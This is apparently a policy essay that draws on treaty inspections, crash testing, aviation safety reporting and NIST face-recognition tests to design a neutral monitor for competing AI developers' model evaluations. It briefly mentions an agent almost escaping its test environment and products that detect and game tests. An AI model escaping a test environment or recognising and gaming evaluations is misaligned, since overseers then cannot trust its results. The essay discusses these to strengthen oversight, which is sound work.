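The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel called for UN peacekeepers, but the Security Council would not approve them. The two countries instead created the Multinational Force and Observers, or MFO, which took over in April 1982. Under the 1981 founding protocol, published by the MFO, Egypt and Israel jointly appoint its director-general for a renewable four-year term and can replace that person early. They also approve the budget and choose which countries may send troops. The force commander cannot have the same nationality as the director-general.

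The MFO must inspect at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either government asks. It reports its findings to both governments at the same time, within 24 hours of an inspection. The government at fault then has 48 hours to correct a confirmed violation. Staff must keep non-public information secret even after they leave.

Egypt and Israel share equally any costs of the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) that others do not cover. In practice, Egypt, Israel and the United States contribute equal amounts, and other countries give smaller sums. The MFO's history, *Origins*, says equal funding was meant to give each government an active interest in the organisation's work, while obliging the negotiators to find ways to keep it objective. This is better than having one side pay for everything. But equal shares don't make a monitor independent of its funders, since either party could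 hold up the budget by withholding approval.

The MFO's main weakness is that the public cannot easily check what it has found. Asharq Al-Awsat's *قلق متصاعد في إسرائيل من «الحضور» العسكري المصري بسيناء* reports that in late 2026 an Israeli media outlet alleged that Egyptian forces in the Sinai exceeded the treaty's limits, and a retired Egyptian general replied that Egypt had never broken the treaty. The Israeli outlet acknowledged that Israel had approved earlier increases to help Egypt fight terrorism. Africanews' *Egypt conducts live-fire military exercises near Israeli border* (2026) reports that some Israeli media treated an Egyptian exercise as threatening although Egypt had coordinated it with Israel under the treaty.

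The protocol provides for reports to the two governments but not to the public, which may help the governments settle violations quietly. AI developers who want customers to believe their evaluation scores need a monitor that can also publish its findings.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other without a neutral party under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which they signed in 1987. They agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. To check that neither resumed production, each could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories for up to 13 years. American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and Soviet inspectors lived at Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for a banned American missile. The host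 country could object to individual inspectors, and the inspecting country paid for most of its own monitoring.

Votkinsk was the harder case because the plant still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 closely resembled a stage of the banned SS-20. American inspectors watched the gates around the clock, measured vehicles and looked inside any large enough to hold an SS-20. Finished missiles came out in sealed canisters, and the Americans could have only eight opened each year. They could also use imaging equipment that did not damage the missile, so they built an X-ray scanner called CargoScan, which examined a section of the missile through the canister wall.

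In March 1990, when the scanner was ready, Soviet officials objected to how the Americans planned to operate it, fearing it could reveal more than the treaty allowed. Several missiles then left the plant unscanned, over the inspectors' protests. The governments settled the matter within weeks, and scanning began. The treaty had granted a right to take images but left the details of the machine to later talks. Two years after signing, the factory had missiles ready to ship and the parties were still arguing over what an image might show.

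AI developers could easily repeat this mistake by giving a monitor "access to logs" without specifying which fields it can read or what it may keep. They also need to decide whether a model can go on sale while they argue about it.

Gate inspection worked at Votkinsk for the full 13 years, and the American inspectors did not need to enter the assembly halls. Rivals can monitor each other effectively if each has inspectors on the other's territory, because a country that mistreats foreign inspectors can expect its own to be mistreated in return. With three or more AI developers of different sizes, the threat of retaliation is less evenly balanced.

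### UNSCOM, UNMOVIC and borrowed staff

Iraq had little say over its inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. In principle, UNSCOM could inspect any site without notice. It oversaw the destruction of large stocks of weapons and helped expose a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied.

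UNSCOM relied on governments for much of its expertise. They lent it inspectors and often went on paying them, and the United States supplied surveillance flights. When Iraq moved documents and equipment ahead of inspections, UNSCOM began to intercept Iraqi communications with help from national intelligence services. The interception made operational sense, but it gave people who also worked for their own governments a central role in the inspectorate.

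In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had gone further, hiding equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM's leaders. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them back. Iraq had long used accusations of spying as an excuse to obstruct the inspectors, and the eavesdropping made those accusations partly true.

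In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. Its inspectors were UN employees paid out of Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them information in return. Some of the most experienced weapons specialists worked for governments, so the new rules left UNMOVIC with many newcomers to train.

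It is hard to say how well the reform worked, because UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months, from November 2002 until just before the American-led invasion of March 2003. The reform removed the most obvious conflict of loyalty, though it could not stop a determined intelligence service from recruiting a UN employee. An AI monitor that borrows engineers from developer B has the same conflict of loyalty when those engineers examine developer C's model, even if they behave perfectly.

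### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Inspectors face a harder version of the same problem in nuclear disarmament. They need to know that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, because a state could hand over a dummy and keep the weapon. They could check by measuring the object's radiation, but a detailed measurement can reveal how the warhead is built. The host country is not allowed to disclose that to an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons.

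An information barrier is a device that makes the secret measurement and reveals only an agreed answer. The procedure usually runs as follows:

1. Both sides agree on questions with a yes or no answer, such as whether a container holds more than a set mass of plutonium.
2. They design the device together, keep it as simple as possible and build several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks some copies at random to take away and dismantle, and another for the measurement. The host examines its own copies for hidden transmitters or memory.
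4. The inspector tests the chosen device on harmless objects with known properties, including some that should fail.
5. The host brings in the closed container. A detector measures its radiation inside a shielded box, a processor compares the result with the agreed limits, and a green or red light comes on.
6. The host keeps the device, because it has been exposed to secret data.

The host must be sure that the device reveals only the colour of its light, and the inspector must be sure that the light reflects the measurement. These needs conflict because the inspector would like to take the device apart after the measurement, when the host can least allow it. Picking copies at random helps because the host does not know beforehand which ones the inspector will dismantle, so rigging even one is risky. Both sides must also seal and watch the chosen device so that the host cannot alter it afterwards.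 In computing, the nearest counterpart to an information barrier is a secure enclave.

The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, developed this approach for Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency was to verify material from dismantled weapons by checking that plutonium was present, that it was of weapons grade and that there was more than an agreed minimum. The three parties made good technical progress, but the system never went into regular use. The checks also could not prove that the plutonium came from a warhead, because any large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass all three.

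The UK–Norway Initiative began in 2007 to study whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such checks. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed state and British participants played inspectors from a country without such weapons. They used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The two countries also developed an information barrier together, so both knew what the barrier's components were meant to do. However, the exercise was an easy test because the countries were allies with no real warhead at stake and little reason to cheat.

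### Comparing two objects and learning nothing else

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a different method in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their method avoids recording secret information, whereas an information barrier measures it and then hides it.

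The inspector first needs a reference warhead known to be genuine, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile. Neutrons are then fired through the reference and the item under test, and detectors behind each object count those that get through. These counts would normally form a picture of the warhead's interior, so to prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with the "negative" of the expected picture.

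Suppose the parties agree on a total of N = 10,000 for every detector. If the host expects μ = 4,000 neutrons to reach a particular detector through a genuine warhead, it preloads that detector with N − μ = 6,000 counts. A genuine item adds about 4,000, bringing the reading to about 10,000. Every other detector gives about the same reading, so the picture is blank. If a fake lets 5,000 neutrons through there, the reading is about 11,000. Random variation in a count of 10,000 is about √10,000, or 100, so an excess of 1,000 is very unlikely to be chance.

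The preloaded count must vary randomly too. If it were always 6,000, only the other 4,000 counts would vary, and an inspector could estimate that number from the scatter in repeated readings. When both parts vary as independent neutron counts do, the total has the same distribution for every genuine item, whatever μ is.

A dishonest host might preload the detectors to match a fake. The host must therefore prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the item under test. A set preloaded for the fake gives the wrong result behind the real warhead. The host therefore has at most a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in each round, and at most a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) over five independent rounds.

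The proposal relied on computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, tested the idea physically on arrangements of metal cubes and could tell matching patterns from different ones. That supports the physics, but nobody has used the method to verify a real warhead under a treaty. The inspector also has to trust that the reference is genuine, because if it is fake, any fake that matches it will pass even a perfect comparison.

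### What carries over to AI tests

A missile is a single physical object, so inspectors can watch the factory gate, count the missiles that come out and confirm that a particular one has been destroyed. An AI model can be copied over a network while the original stays in place, and inspectors cannot tell from the original that a copy exists. Rules that depend on counting objects therefore carry over badly to AI, though rules about who appoints the monitor and who receives its findings carry over fairly well.

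| Feature | Where states used it | Does it carry over to AI tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of nominees from each side | Korea | As observers, yes. As judges, no, because they can block findings or form alliances |
| Inspection at declared entry points | Korea | Poorly. Data can travel by routes that nobody has declared |
| Checking a site's function without studying its equipment | Sinai | Yes. A monitor can check which model is running without learning how it works |
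| The same report to all parties at the same time | Sinai | Yes for shared findings, but each developer's secrets need separate handling, and customers need a public version |
| Equal funding | Korea and the MFO | Partly. It limits one funder's influence, but small developers may not be able to afford an equal share |
| Round-the-clock watch on the exits | Votkinsk and Magna | Only for hardware. It cannot show that nobody has copied the weights or the questions |
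| A few inspections chosen by the inspector | Votkinsk | Yes. A monitor can pick released versions at random and test them again |
| Inspectors with no other employer | UNMOVIC | Yes, although the monitor may lose access to some of the best specialists |
| A device that reveals only the agreed answer | Trilateral and UK–Norway Initiatives | Yes, if both sides can check the software and hardware. Many detailed scores can reveal more than one yes or no |
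| Comparison with a trusted reference | Zero-knowledge proposal | Yes, and more exactly than with warheads, because two files either match or differ. It cannot show which file customers are using |
| Destroying or returning the object | INF Treaty and Iraq | No. Deleting one copy of a file does not prove that there are no others |

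## How competing companies already share neutral test centres and data holders

Competing companies can have better reasons to accept a monitor than hostile states do. A good test result may win them a contract, and pooled data may warn them of a fault that has already affected a rival. Several industries have run such arrangements for years, though the arrangements differ sharply in how much a firm loses by staying out.

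### Face recognition software on NIST's machines

NIST has evaluated face recognition since 2000. Its tests cover verification, where software checks whether two photographs show the same person, and identification, where it searches for one face among millions. Romine's *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, a NIST director's 2020 testimony to Congress, describes the programme as free and open to any organisation in the world.

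Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, and NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) set out the procedure, which NIST kept when it later renamed the programme:

1. The developer signs an agreement under its own name. NIST accepts no anonymous entries.
2. The developer fits its software to an interface that NIST has published, and compiles it. Compiled software runs normally but is hard to read, so the developer keeps its source code and training data to itself.
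3. The developer runs the software on a few validation images, then encrypts the package and sends it with the outputs. NIST repeats the run to check that it gets the same outputs. These images need not resemble the ones in the real test.
4. NIST times the software and runs it on its own computers against photographs that the developer never sees. The software may not learn from them or contact a server. If it tries to make a connection, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.
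5. NIST publishes the error rates, speed and memory use under the developer's name. It reissues the whole report each time, so readers can compare new entries with older ones.

The photographs come from the FBI, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, so developers have little chance of training on them. In 2019 NIST used about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people.

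A developer can withdraw only before NIST receives its software. After that, NIST publishes the result, good or bad. This prevents developers from privately testing many versions and reporting only the best, as one developer did with 27 versions on Chatbot Arena.

In March 2026 the verification test included more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Neurotechnology, a regular participant, puts the number higher, at 451 developers in NIST's table. The October and November 2026 updates included entries from 38 developers, 13 of them new, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*.

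Each developer may enter a test once every four months. Grother and colleagues say the limit is meant to slow down developers who would tune their software to the test data, and to save computing power. Paravision is now on its 23rd entry, a total that would take more than seven years to reach at the current rate. The number of entries doesn't seem to decide the ranking, though. A newcomer, TrueSight Laboratories, submitted its first algorithm and tied for first place on three of four sets of photographs.

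NIST has also made the identification test harder to enter. According to Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition identification tests reopen with new entry rules*, newcomers must first qualify through the verification test from 30 November 2026. They may miss at most 2.5% of genuine matches between visa and border photographs, at a setting that accepts one false match in a million. The best algorithms miss 0.14%, so this requirement should exclude only weak entries.

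Firms take part in NIST's facial-recognition tests partly because vendors generally have no idea how their accuracy compares with anyone else's, as NIST's Patrick Grother says in Kaye's *This little-known facial-recognition accuracy test has big influence*. They also take part to win sales, since many public and private buyers expect or require a NIST result, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*.

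Companies can still stay out of a neutral test, as Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM all did with the 2018 identification test. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*, Amazon argued that its Rekognition service combined several models and data systems that nobody could test in isolation. Grother replied that other companies with cloud services, including Microsoft, had managed to submit their software. Bad publicity was not enough to make Amazon take part. Harwell (2019), in *Federal study confirms racial bias of many facial-recognition systems*, named it as a notable absentee, but it was still selling Rekognition to police.

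Amazon's argument was self-serving, but Amazon was right that the method has a limit. NIST tests a component, which may be a prototype that the developer has never sold. A buyer therefore has to make sure the contract names the exact version NIST tested.

### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation has neutral bodies that hold information about mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew and air traffic control misunderstood each other about when the plane could descend. A United crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

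The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore paid NASA, which had no power over pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) from 1976.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA. Its analysts may contact the author for details. They then remove the part of the form that identifies the author, date-stamp it and return it as a receipt. They also remove other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. NASA says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

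The protection from penalties is narrower than the promise of secrecy. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, but accidents and crimes fall outside this rule, and NASA passes such reports to the authorities. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record. It will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot

- broke the rule inadvertently, without an accident, a crime or a lack of competence;
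- sent NASA a report within ten days; and
- has had no other violation in the previous five years.

The receipt proves that the pilot reported in time. Reporting is voluntary, but a pilot who doesn't report gives up that protection. The protection is a good incentive because it is worth most to someone who has just made a mistake and would otherwise have reason to hide it.

### Pooling data from rival airlines

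ASRS protects individuals, whereas the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which began in 2007, had to persuade companies to take part. The FAA pays for it, but the data go to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. NBAA, the US business aviation association, describes MITRE as a trusted third party that reassures operators with privacy concerns.

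MITRE combines safety reports from crews with data from flight recorders and air traffic surveillance, and removes identifying details. One early study of cockpit warnings that an aircraft was too close to the ground led to three industry-wide safety measures. By 2019 the members included 47 airlines, 88 business aircraft operators and five manufacturers, according to NBAA (2019).

ASIAS promised airlines that it would keep their data confidential and would not use it to punish them. Each operator signs an agreement on how ASIAS may use its data. In 2012 Congress barred the FAA from releasing such voluntary safety data to the public. The rule is more explicit in a similar scheme for air traffic control providers, whose trade association, CANSO, forbids members to use one another's data for regulation, competition, punishment or lawsuits (CANSO, 2024).

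In return, participating airlines have also been able to compare their own safety figures with an anonymous industry average since 2010, according to ASIAS's *About*. Small operators benefit most, because a rare problem may never show up in their own flights. An airline that refuses to join faces no penalty but loses this comparison. These accounts come from the programme and its supporters, so they are better evidence of what ASIAS offered than of why any particular airline joined.

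AI developers could use a body like this to share reports of near misses, such as an agent that almost escaped its test environment. They would be unwise to use it for scores, because customers need to know which developer's score they are reading.

### How Euro NCAP gets its cars

NIST tests what a developer chooses to send. Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997, tries to test the car a customer would get. Its members include European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups.

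An assessment needs up to four cars. If the model is already on sale, Euro NCAP generally buys them anonymously from one or more dealers, according to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*. The manufacturer learns the vehicle identification numbers only when the cars have reached the laboratory. It can then confirm their specification but can no longer prepare them for the tests.

Manufacturers often want a rating ready for the launch, before dealers have any stock. According to the motoring site DrivingElectric, Euro NCAP then picks early production cars at random, either from the production line or from a list the manufacturer supplies. If the manufacturer has secretly strengthened ten of the 20 cars on a list and Euro NCAP picks four at random, the chance that all four are strengthened is about 4%. But if the manufacturer strengthens all 20, every car tested will be a strengthened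 one, so a list is weaker protection than a visit to a dealer.

Other rules help deter this kind of cheating. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) requires cars from normal series production, with the latest software. The laboratory checks that the software version on the car's display matches the one the manufacturer declared, and Euro NCAP publishes the version. If inspectors find a prototype part in the car, Euro NCAP holds back the rating and repeats the test at the manufacturer's expense. The manufacturer also loses the convenience of selection from a list for its next two models. Euro NCAP instead takes those cars from dealers or the factory, at least a month after the first deliveries to customers.

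These rules deal with specially built cars. They do less against an ordinary production car whose software recognises a test, as Volkswagen's did.

Manufacturers pay for many of the tests and in return get a rating they can advertise. Euro NCAP has the final say on which laboratory is used, and no brand may use the same one more than three times in a row. A manufacturer that gets a bad result can request another test only if it has found the cause, will fix the problem in production and will update the cars it has already sold.

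A manufacturer can't keep a car out of Euro NCAP's programme by refusing to take part. Any member can nominate a model and pay for its test, and each member sponsors at least one model a year. If the manufacturer withholds information that Euro NCAP needs for part of the assessment, the car gets no score for that part. This gives manufacturers a good reason to co-operate even when they would rather not be rated.

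### MLCommons and tests written by competitors

MLCommons is a non-profit consortium of chip makers, cloud companies, AI developers and universities. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software that engineers from Google, Baidu and several universities started in 2018. Members write the tests together in working groups.

For MLPerf, companies run the tests on their own machines and check each other's work. Every company hands in its results, code and logs by the same deadline. In the "closed" division, companies must all use equivalent models and reach the same accuracy, so that the results mostly reflect speed. The "open" division lets them change the model. For a few weeks after the deadline, the companies can inspect one another's entries and raise objections, which a committee settles. MLCommons then publishes all the accepted results on the same day.

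Rivals make good reviewers because they know the tricks and gain from exposing them. But a company can withdraw an entry before publication, so a disappointing result may never appear, and NIST's rule is better on this point.

AILuminate, a safety test that MLCommons launched in 2024, checks how chatbots respond to about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and suicide. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half private for official grading. Trask and colleagues report that MLCommons supplied some of the private prompts for the 2026 double-blind pilot with Google DeepMind.

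Critics object that members of a consortium shape the test they will later take. MLPerf has some protection against this, because a chip maker that proposes a task suited only to its own chips has to get it past its competitors. But competition doesn't prevent a test from being too easy for everybody or leaving out a weakness all the members share. Large companies can also spare more engineers for the working groups. Keeping the prompts private solves only part of the problem, because a member that helped define the hazards and the grading standard can train for both without seeing the prompts.

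If the companies were excluded, outsiders might write a test that is independent but irrelevant, because the companies know which tasks customers run and which shortcuts are possible. A sensible compromise is to let the companies comment on what the test measures, and have people with no stake in the result write the final questions and set the pass mark.

Membership gives a company this influence, and MLPerf results help it sell hardware. A company that doesn't take part can still publish its own figures, but it can't present them as official MLPerf results. MLCommons can't fine it, whereas FINRA can fine the US brokers it regulates.

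### Testing models that change every month

NIST and Euro NCAP both depend on physically having the product. Developers A, B and C sell access to models on their own servers, and may change those models at any time. This makes several of the rules harder to apply.

NIST can keep its photographs secret because it runs the software on its own machines without a network connection. The monitor could do the same with A's model if A handed over the weights, but A would risk far more than a face recognition firm does by submitting one compiled program. MLCommons' MedPerf platform, which Trask and colleagues describe, tests medical AI on private data that never leave the institution holding them, but the model's owner still has to send the model there. With an API, the model stays with its owner but the test data have to be sent to it, so unless the parties can use a secure enclave, one of them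 has to let its model or data out of its control.

Amazon's objection is also stronger for today's AI products than it was for face recognition. A chatbot may depend on search, filters and other tools that run on separate servers. Testing the model alone is useful for comparing one model with another, but customers use the whole product.

If B releases a new version every month, NIST's limit of one entry every four months would let the monitor test only three of the 12 versions each year. The monitor could instead test every version but give B the results every four months, which would still slow down tuning. That works if the model runs on the monitor's computers. Over an API, every test exposes the questions again, and B could collect them without waiting for a score.

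Using fresh questions each month would solve that problem but make the scores less precise. If the monitor divided its 500 questions among 12 monthly tests, each test would have about 41. For a model that gets 83% right, the margin of error would grow from about 3 percentage points either way to about 12, so most monthly changes would be too small to detect. The monitor would do better to save the full set for major releases and use a small, disposable set to check for large changes in between.

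Euro NCAP buys cars anonymously, which is a cheap and fairly easy method for the monitor to copy. The monitor can open ordinary customer accounts and compare the public model's answers with those of the model B submitted. However, B's public model may change later, whereas a car stays the same once the laboratory has it. B might also recognise the monitor's accounts. A published version number helps only if B updates it whenever the model changes.

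Removing names protects three developers less well than 47 airlines. Suppose A, B and C report 4, 7 and 13 serious incidents, and the monitor publishes only the average, 8. A can multiply by three, subtract its own 4 and learn that B and C reported 20 between them. If B shares its figure with A, they can work out C's exactly. A description of a single incident may also identify the developer whose product was involved. The monitor would have to publish general lessons instead of figures. It would also have to take legal advice first, because exchanging data among so few competitors can raise problems under competition law.

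C may refuse to take part. The monitor can still buy access to C's public model and publish a score, much as Euro NCAP can test a car without an invitation, though C's terms of service may restrict this. The monitor can't test C's unreleased models without C's help. Large customers have more influence over C than the monitor does. If they require a score before they sign a contract, as many buyers of face recognition do, C will lose sales by refusing.

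## Choosing, funding and governing a body that rivals will accept

C has good reason to refuse if it doubts the monitor's neutrality. It may suspect that A pays most of the monitor's bills, or that the director hopes to work for B. A promise of independence won't reassure C, but C can check who controls the monitor's leaders, money, staff and equipment.

### Six things to check

| What to check | How a developer could gain influence | A rule that helps |
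|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the leaders | It fills the board with its own people | All the developers approve the director, and outsiders hold most of the board seats |
| Who pays | It threatens to stop paying after a bad result | Several payers commit money years ahead |
| Who owns shares | Staff profit when its share price rises | Staff own no shares directly in any developer |
| Where staff come from and go next | Staff favour a former or future employer | Staff don't test a recent employer, and wait before joining a company they have tested |
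| Who can dismiss the monitor | It removes a director who publishes bad news | The director has a fixed term, and no developer can end it alone |
| Who owns the computers | It reads the test data or cuts off the service | The monitor owns its machines, or rents them from a company with no stake in the result |

Conflicts of interest from share ownership are hard to rule out. Anthropic's shares went on public sale in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. An evaluator's pension fund may therefore own part of Anthropic without the evaluator having chosen it, and a ban on all such holdings would exclude almost everybody. Former employees are a bigger problem. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that they usually have to wait before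 they can sell their shares. Keeping a former employee away from tests of their old company's models is not enough, since the company's shares may also rise when a rival's model does badly.

Rivals may also object to the monitor's choice of computing provider. Google rents out computing power, builds its own models and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. If the monitor ran its tests on Google's machines, OpenAI could reasonably ask who else might see the data.

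A monitor can pass all six checks and still have nothing to test if developers deny it access. Developers now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. So even if a developer doesn't pay a monitor, it can punish the monitor by giving it less access.

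### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for the most capable AI models. The industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive technical staff and a lot of computing power.

Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. It would consult the developers on its first tests, but would later write its own and keep them hidden so that nobody could tune a model to them. Once the process had been shown to work, a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States.

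Thirty days is about 21 working days, just over the 20 that evaluators' voluntary standard describes as often necessary. But "up to" sets a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model two days before release and still comply with the rule.

In the essay, Hassabis says only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The better-known promise of a "majority-independent" board comes from Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), which draws on an interview with him. Independent members would need a majority to outvote the industry. Even a majority may not stay independent. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change over time. For example, a professor with no ties to the industry might join the board and later accept a research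 grant from B.

According to thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Nate Soares of MIRI, a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from AI, objected that Hassabis had no plan for when a model proved dangerous. This is a little unfair, because Hassabis wants passing the tests to become compulsory and says the body could coordinate a slowdown. But he doesn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary.

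### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis wanted federal oversight from the start, and the White House considered a similar plan. That plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't get enough support within the administration. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with its rivals (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight.

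Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies have not said how it would enforce any of this. They have reportedly approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about leading it, and have not decided whether the body should test models itself (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). By early December they had not confirmed a launch or a chief executive.

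The plan is weak on the first of the six checks because the companies that the authority would judge are choosing its chief executive. Somebody has to choose the first one, but the founders could fix this by giving an independent board the power to appoint the next. If the authority only sets standards, A, B and C will still need a neutral monitor to run their 500 questions.

### What FINRA has that the new authority would lack

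Hassabis and the three companies both took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, as their model. It is a private body that regulates American brokers and lives mainly on fees from them. Above it stands a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The system works like this:

1. US law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA.
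2. FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC must approve most of them before they take effect.
3. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them.
4. A member that disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.
5. The SEC inspects FINRA itself.

FINRA's board must also have more public members than industry members.

Without the SEC and the law behind it, FINRA would first lose compulsory membership. A broker that leaves FINRA can no longer do business with the public, but a developer that left the Standards Authority could go on selling its models. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can survive losing one. The Standards Authority would start with three companies, and if they shared the cost equally, losing one would cut its income by a third.

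Developers would also lose the right to appeal to somebody outside the industry. A US federal appeals court protected this right in 2024, when it ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A small developer that failed the Standards Authority's test could complain only to a body that its largest competitors had set up.

Government supervision doesn't guarantee good work. FINRA and the SEC both failed to catch Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud ran for decades until 2008.

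### Objections to an industry body, and the replies

Dario Amodei, whose company is one of the three founders, wants stronger public powers than the Standards Authority would have. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* takes the US aviation regulator as its model. Qualified third parties would have to test the most powerful models, and the government could block a release. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, so he is less attached to a state-run laboratory than the aviation comparison suggests. A great advantage of this approach is that no developer could escape a bad result by leaving.

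The agency's main danger is political interference. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios. Amodei can reply that this happened because there was no proper law. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests letting the agency act only on a short list of violations, such as a missing or inadequate evaluation. The agency might also have to persuade a court before imposing a penalty. These limits would help, but they would also slow its response to a truly dangerous model.

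Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the leading companies of forming a cartel. The case for this view is strong. Large companies can afford tests that would strain a small one, and those that write the standard know its contents before anyone else. They might also agree to delay their products together and present the delay as a safety measure. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has similar worries and warned that people could see requests for exemptions from competition law as "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

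Hassabis would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, and would open the top category to anyone whose model qualified. The exemption answers the complaint about cost for most small companies. It doesn't help a company that is about to reach the frontier, because a body funded by its established rivals would decide where the frontier begins.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes any industry-wide coordination. He argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, and that each should be responsible for its own products. His argument has some merit. A company whose model causes a disaster may lose its customers and face ruinous lawsuits, and several companies using different methods are less likely to all miss the same problem than companies that rely on the same test. But these incentives are weaker when the harm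 falls on people who never bought the product, and they give customers no way to compare one company's product with another's.

Others object that the industry would be policing itself. David Robinson, who led safety work at OpenAI before he resigned, said the White House's voluntary accord was "no substitute for hard law", according to the Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026). His criticism applies equally to a standards body that its members can leave.

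The supporters' best reply is that the Standards Authority could start work sooner than legislation could take effect. Hassabis wanted a body to be working within months, whereas most measures in one of the bills now before Congress would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Supporters also have a good precedent in Germany's TÜV system of safety inspection, which grew out of an association that more than 20 businessmen founded to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. But those businessmen owned boilers that might explode, and an insurer loses money when its inspectors miss a fault. The Standards Authority would have no such stake. It would still be a reasonable way to start if its founders promised to hand over its powers to a body with legal authority by a fixed date.

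### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for each developer to hire and pay its own evaluator for each test, but accounting shows the danger of this. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its books and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. The US Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and set up a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors.

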